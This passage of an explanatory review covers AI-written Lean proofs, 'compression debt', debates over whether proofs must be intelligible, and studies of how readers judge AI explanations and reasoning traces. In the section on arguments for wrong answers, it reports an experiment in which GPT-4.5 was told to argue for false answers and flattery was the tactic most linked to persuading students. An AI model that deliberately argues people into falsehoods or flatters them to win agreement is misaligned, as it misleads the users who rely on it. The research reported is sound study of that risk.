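A chain of 347 such lemmas would expand to more than 10¹⁰⁴ lines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) reports a similar expansion in real mathematics, where the longest proof in Mathlib grows from about 600 lines to 10¹⁰⁴ when written out in Lean's basic terms. The paper suggests that human mathematics stays in the rare areas where such compression is possible, and that AI systems should look for these areas too, because results there are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable.

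Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the available compression AI-written proofs use. The study covers 96 projects from OpenAI's library and compares them with Mathlib. Its main measure amounts to

realized compression = length saved by reuse ÷ length that full reuse would save

Realized compression was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib's. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps with no reuse and 400 with every repeated part shared, so full reuse saves 600 steps. The proof would have 814 steps at 31% and 562 at 73%.

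Some of this gap comes from automation, meaning commands that make Lean search for a proof and can generate a lot of detail. Among proofs without automation, the figures were 55% and 86%. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. But OpenAI's proofs were longer mainly because they used more automation, and without it they could be compressed no more than Mathlib's.

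A second study, *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), compared three whole human-written libraries, including Mathlib, with four AI-generated ones. An *inline claim* is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can cite it. "Text used once" is the share of the code in items that exactly one other item uses. A *private* item is unavailable to other files.

| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private items |
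|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

The AI-generated libraries have more inline claims and far more private items than the other libraries, but the two groups differ less consistently in reuse. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti have less text that is used only once than PhysLib does.

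The purpose of a proof may matter as much as its author. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. Someone who wants to prove one theorem has little reason to turn every step into a lemma for others. But only 3.3% of the archive's items are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in private items. Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI drafted some of it. The comparison may therefore show the effect of careful review as much as that of human authorship.

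A December 2026 paper measures what it calls *compression debt*, the extent to which a proof is written out in full instead of divided into named lemmas. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), written by a language model, summarizes the main results. The paper compares 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with those of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times longer. The choice of problems may explain part of this difference, since a short statement can be very hard to prove, like the Riemann hypothesis.

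Both people and AI agents were less likely to build on theorems with high compression debt. Among theorems of the same length, the ones agents built on had about as much debt as the ones people built on, even though the agents' own proofs had far more debt than people's. Later review and maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few percent over several years, so routine upkeep would not bring the agents' proofs down to the human level of debt. The Riemann proof, by contrast, became much shorter in five days because a team set out to rewrite it.

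### Whether a proof must bring understanding

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes question without really solving the problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. Enormously complicated logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write one without understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof provides certainty, and that an inspiring argument with gaps can also hold a subject back. They require a solution to be both correct and intelligible.

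In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede write that a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. A Lean proof partly preserves this independence. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat them without trusting Alpöge or Claude. They still have to trust the software and the machine, and they learn only that the theorem is true, not why.

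Other critics are more concerned about the effect on the field. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so the answer alone would change little for them. Much of the problem's value to mathematicians lies in the methods people develop while trying to solve it.

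Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". His example, which does not involve AI, is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, so even if it is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for. But Mochizuki's proof also lacks general acceptance, whereas Lean has settled whether the Riemann proof is correct.

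DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof. The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample to that claim about belief, because experts accepted it within a day without reading most of it. The argument about attention is harder to answer, because a specialist who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 14 years to read 722 manuscripts.

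A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Number theorists have proved many results of the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and those that rely on the case Alpöge proved now hold without the "if". Even Bastounis and colleagues, who worry about incomprehensible proofs, agree that it can be useful to know only whether Lean accepts a proof.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that many objections to AI in mathematics confuse fears about jobs and the status quo with the purpose of mathematical research. He wants people to remain able to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks research should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or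 both.

Juhász and the critics all value understanding, and much of their disagreement is about whether understanding will follow once the answer is known. The Riemann case gives some reason for optimism, since readers had an outline of the argument almost at once and a far shorter proof within a week. Stan Letovsky, who studied how programmers make sense of unfamiliar code, hopes that some of what researchers know about understanding software will carry over to proofs (Letovsky, *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, 2026).

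Someone still has to be willing to write the explanations, and Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. AI developers may have their own reason to help, because if their agents also avoid building on long, tangled proofs, proofs with reusable lemmas would be more useful to the next generation of models as well as to people.

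## How readers follow and judge generated explanations

A reader may find an explanation convincing, learn something from it, or notice that it is wrong. Researchers often measure only one of these, although they can come apart. Suppose that someone believes the explanation that adds cuts of 25% and 10% to make 35% and prices the coat at 52 pounds:

| Outcome | What a researcher asks | What this reader answers |
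|---|---|---|
| Liking | How convincing is the explanation? | Very |
| Learning | What does a 50-pound lamp cost after cuts of 20% and then 10%? | 35 pounds (the right answer is 36) |
| Detecting errors | Does the coat cost 52 pounds? | Yes |

A reader who believes a mistaken explanation learns the mistake. By contrast, a mathematician can be certain that a Lean proof is correct and still learn little from it. When annotators rated early models' explanations for plausibility, their ratings measured only how much they liked the explanations.

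### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, and the questions came from exams and trivia quizzes. Few participants were experts, so most had to rely largely on the text.

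One experiment compared answers that came with a long explanation, a short one, or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Responses with no explanation had about 9 words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted answers more with a short explanation than with none, and more still with a long one. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

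The design partly explains these low figures. The models were instructed to write "I am sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of whether the answer was likely to be right, which would mislead anyone who took the words seriously. But people did little better with the models' default explanations, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about their likely errors that was missing from their explanations.

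Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's probability. Readers' confidence was closer to the truth in these cases, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because doubting a model's answer didn't lead them to a better one. When participants rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

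A much smaller experiment suggests that length can affect error detection. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the responses, they had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a reader could catch the error by comparing the last line with the rest.

| Length of response | Wrong responses caught (95% interval) | Right responses accepted | Average of the two |
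|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 71.5% | 48.0% |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 81.1% | 67.7% |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 79.5% | 55.1% |

Someone who accepted every response would average 50%, and readers of short responses did no better. The advantage of medium length is less certain, because each question appeared with only one response and there were only two or three wrong responses at each of the three lengths, seven in total. A single question with an obvious error could produce that advantage. The stronger finding is that people missed many conclusions that contradicted the reasoning just above them.

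### Arguments for wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had GPT-4.5 argue for wrong answers. University students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the model and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

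The 128 students in one experiment never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of its students, and the model that had always been right persuaded 90%. These conversations were about questions on which the students had little confidence. By the researchers' formula, close to 40% would have switched answers by chance.

A later experiment with 420 students made persuasion harder. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

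| Feedback after each question? | Model's earlier advice | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after the message. The experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the rest of the conversation. Across the study, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Feedback taught students to distrust a model that kept getting things wrong, but it also made them easier to mislead when a model with a perfect record argued for a falsehood. Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference.

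The students noticed some falsehoods. In the first conversation, which covered a question they felt sure about, the model won 84% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. This gap disappeared on questions where students had little confidence, which are also the questions people are most likely to take to a model.

The choice of questions probably raised the rates of persuasion, since people get about half of these questions wrong without help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of people could answer, and its participants agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones, even when the model gave no explanation. A model told to deceive may also argue harder for a wrong answer than a model that has made a mistake.

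In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. It was right roughly 70% of the time. All 320 participants saw the facts of each case and the prediction. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not measurably change the accuracy of their decisions.

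Following a model that is usually right should improve accuracy slightly, even if readers can't tell when it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 points more often in every case, they gain 3.5 points from its right predictions and lose 1.5 from its wrong ones, for a net gain of 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that. The greater reliance on wrong predictions is more informative, because explanations that helped people catch mistakes should have reduced it.

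One possible remedy is to have a model argue for both answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), this did not improve people's accuracy overall. In an exploratory analysis, it did help when the model's own guess was wrong, the case that matters most for detecting errors, but confirming this would take a study designed to test it.

### Tutoring advice and software flaws

Other studies are more favourable. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations between maths tutors and young pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o used these to write guidance on how experts respond. The researchers compared it with guidance that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four experts.

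They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each person one set of guidance or none, and had each reply to five pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's, where each score averages usefulness and caring on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Guidance for novices | Gap to experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
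| From interviews with experts | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| GPT-4o, with the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| GPT-4o, with the conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The best guidance from GPT-4o brought novices' scores close to experts' and beat the interview-based guidance by 0.52 points. Most of this advantage was in tone, since the difference in caring was 0.82 points, which implies a difference of only about 0.2 in usefulness that could be chance. GPT-4o's guidance included advice to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read it opened with a remark such as "Good try".

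GPT-4o also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of them, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which probably matters more for learning. Grok 4 Fast, from a different company, produced a similar pattern when it rescored the replies, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o favouring its own advice.

The study gives some evidence that novice tutors learned from a generated text, at least in the short term. It gives no evidence about whether pupils learned, because they never saw the new replies. One pupil had answered 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. One reply worked through the whole calculation to get 56, while another asked the pupil to start with 6 × 9. The scoring rules give more credit to replies that prompt pupils to correct themselves, so a valid and complete explanation can lose points for giving the answer away. Withholding the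 answer may be good teaching, but testing that would require giving the pupils another problem.

Explanations of software flaws have also received high ratings. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) had four models examine functions, the small units that make up a program, for security vulnerabilities. One practitioner rated the explanations for 251 functions from 0 to 2 on both correctness and comprehensiveness. Correctness required the right type of flaw, location and cause. Comprehensiveness also required a way to exploit or repair the flaw.

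Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94 over the two scales and got full marks on both for 93.6% of the functions. GPT-4.1 Mini had the lowest average, 1.84, and 6.8% of its explanations scored 0 for correctness.

The practitioner compared each explanation with the public record of the flaw. This is a good way to check whether an explanation is right, but it doesn't test whether a developer without that record would understand it or notice an error. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so the study doesn't measure how often the models give convincing explanations of flaws that don't exist. The sample may also favour successes, since GPT-4.1 Mini recognized only 75.6% of the vulnerable functions, yet 91.2% of its rated explanations got full marks for correctness.

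### Weaker models as readers

A more direct test of legibility gives the reader something to do with the text. In the test by Roytburg and colleagues, small models such as Phi-3-Mini try to finish a problem from the opening of a correct reasoning trace. The researchers cut each trace at many points, and the main score is

transfer utility = sum of the small model's accuracies at all cuts ÷ number of cuts

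Suppose a small model succeeds 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of a trace. The trace's transfer utility is the average of these rates, 70%. If the model's success rate with another trace stays at 20% until the last quarter and then rises to 100%, that trace scores 40%, although both traces end in the right answer. A trace that began with the answer would score highly without explaining anything, so the researchers repeated the test using only the text before the answer first appeared. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

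Across 84,396 traces from twelve models, transfer utility tended to be lower for more accurate models (a correlation of −0.39) and higher for longer traces (0.68). A concise trace may skip steps that a weaker reader needs but the model that wrote it doesn't. Training is unlikely to correct this by itself, because scores from the three reward models tested were almost unrelated to transfer utility when the comparison was limited to problems that every model had solved.

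Traces that were easier to continue were also easier to check, at least in maths. The researchers planted wrong answers in the middle of traces and asked Phi-3-Mini which traces were wrong. Its F1 score was 0.93 for traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.83 for those from GPT-OSS-120B. On law-school logic puzzles, models raised fewer false alarms on traces that were easier to continue, but they didn't catch more errors. On graduate-level science questions, ease of continuation predicted neither false alarms nor errors caught after the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the facts needed to check a claim.

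Some traces are hard to read even at the level of individual sentences. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese. Roytburg and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which used a language model to search traces for meaningless text. Such a search can find gibberish, but it would not flag a fluent trace that leaves out a step the reader needs.

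Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make traces more readable in *Ring-Zero*, which describes a model with a trillion parameters that learned to reason without examples written by people. Partway through training, they collected the shortest correct traces, had the model remove redundant passages, and retrained the original model on the result. The final traces often divide the work under labels such as "Step 1". The paper evaluates them in three ways:

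- *Comprehensibility:* an LLM judge reads traces from two models for the same problem and picks the better one. On 90 AIME problems, it usually preferred Ring-Zero's traces to those of four other strong models.
- *Reproducibility:* a weaker model trains on the traces and then takes a test. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4% after training on Ring-Zero's traces and 72.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's, although it had 100,000 examples from Ring-Zero and 800,000 from R1.
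- *Efficiency:* the average number of tokens in correct traces. On AIME problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others.

The comprehensibility score is based on a model's choices between traces. The model is also instructed to favor traces with fewer reasoning flaws, so a trace can win because it contains fewer mistakes, even if it is no easier to follow. The reproducibility score is closer to a test of learning, but Ring-Zero is much better at mathematics than the 2025 model it was compared with. Its traces may teach more because they contain better mathematics, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of clearer writing.

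Ring-Zero's traces were short but still trained weaker models well. Roytburg and colleagues found that short traces helped weaker models less, but their small models had to continue a single unfinished trace. If one trace skips a step, a model that trains on 100,000 traces can learn that step from the others. A person reading one explanation is more like one of Roytburg's small models, though neither study tested human readers.
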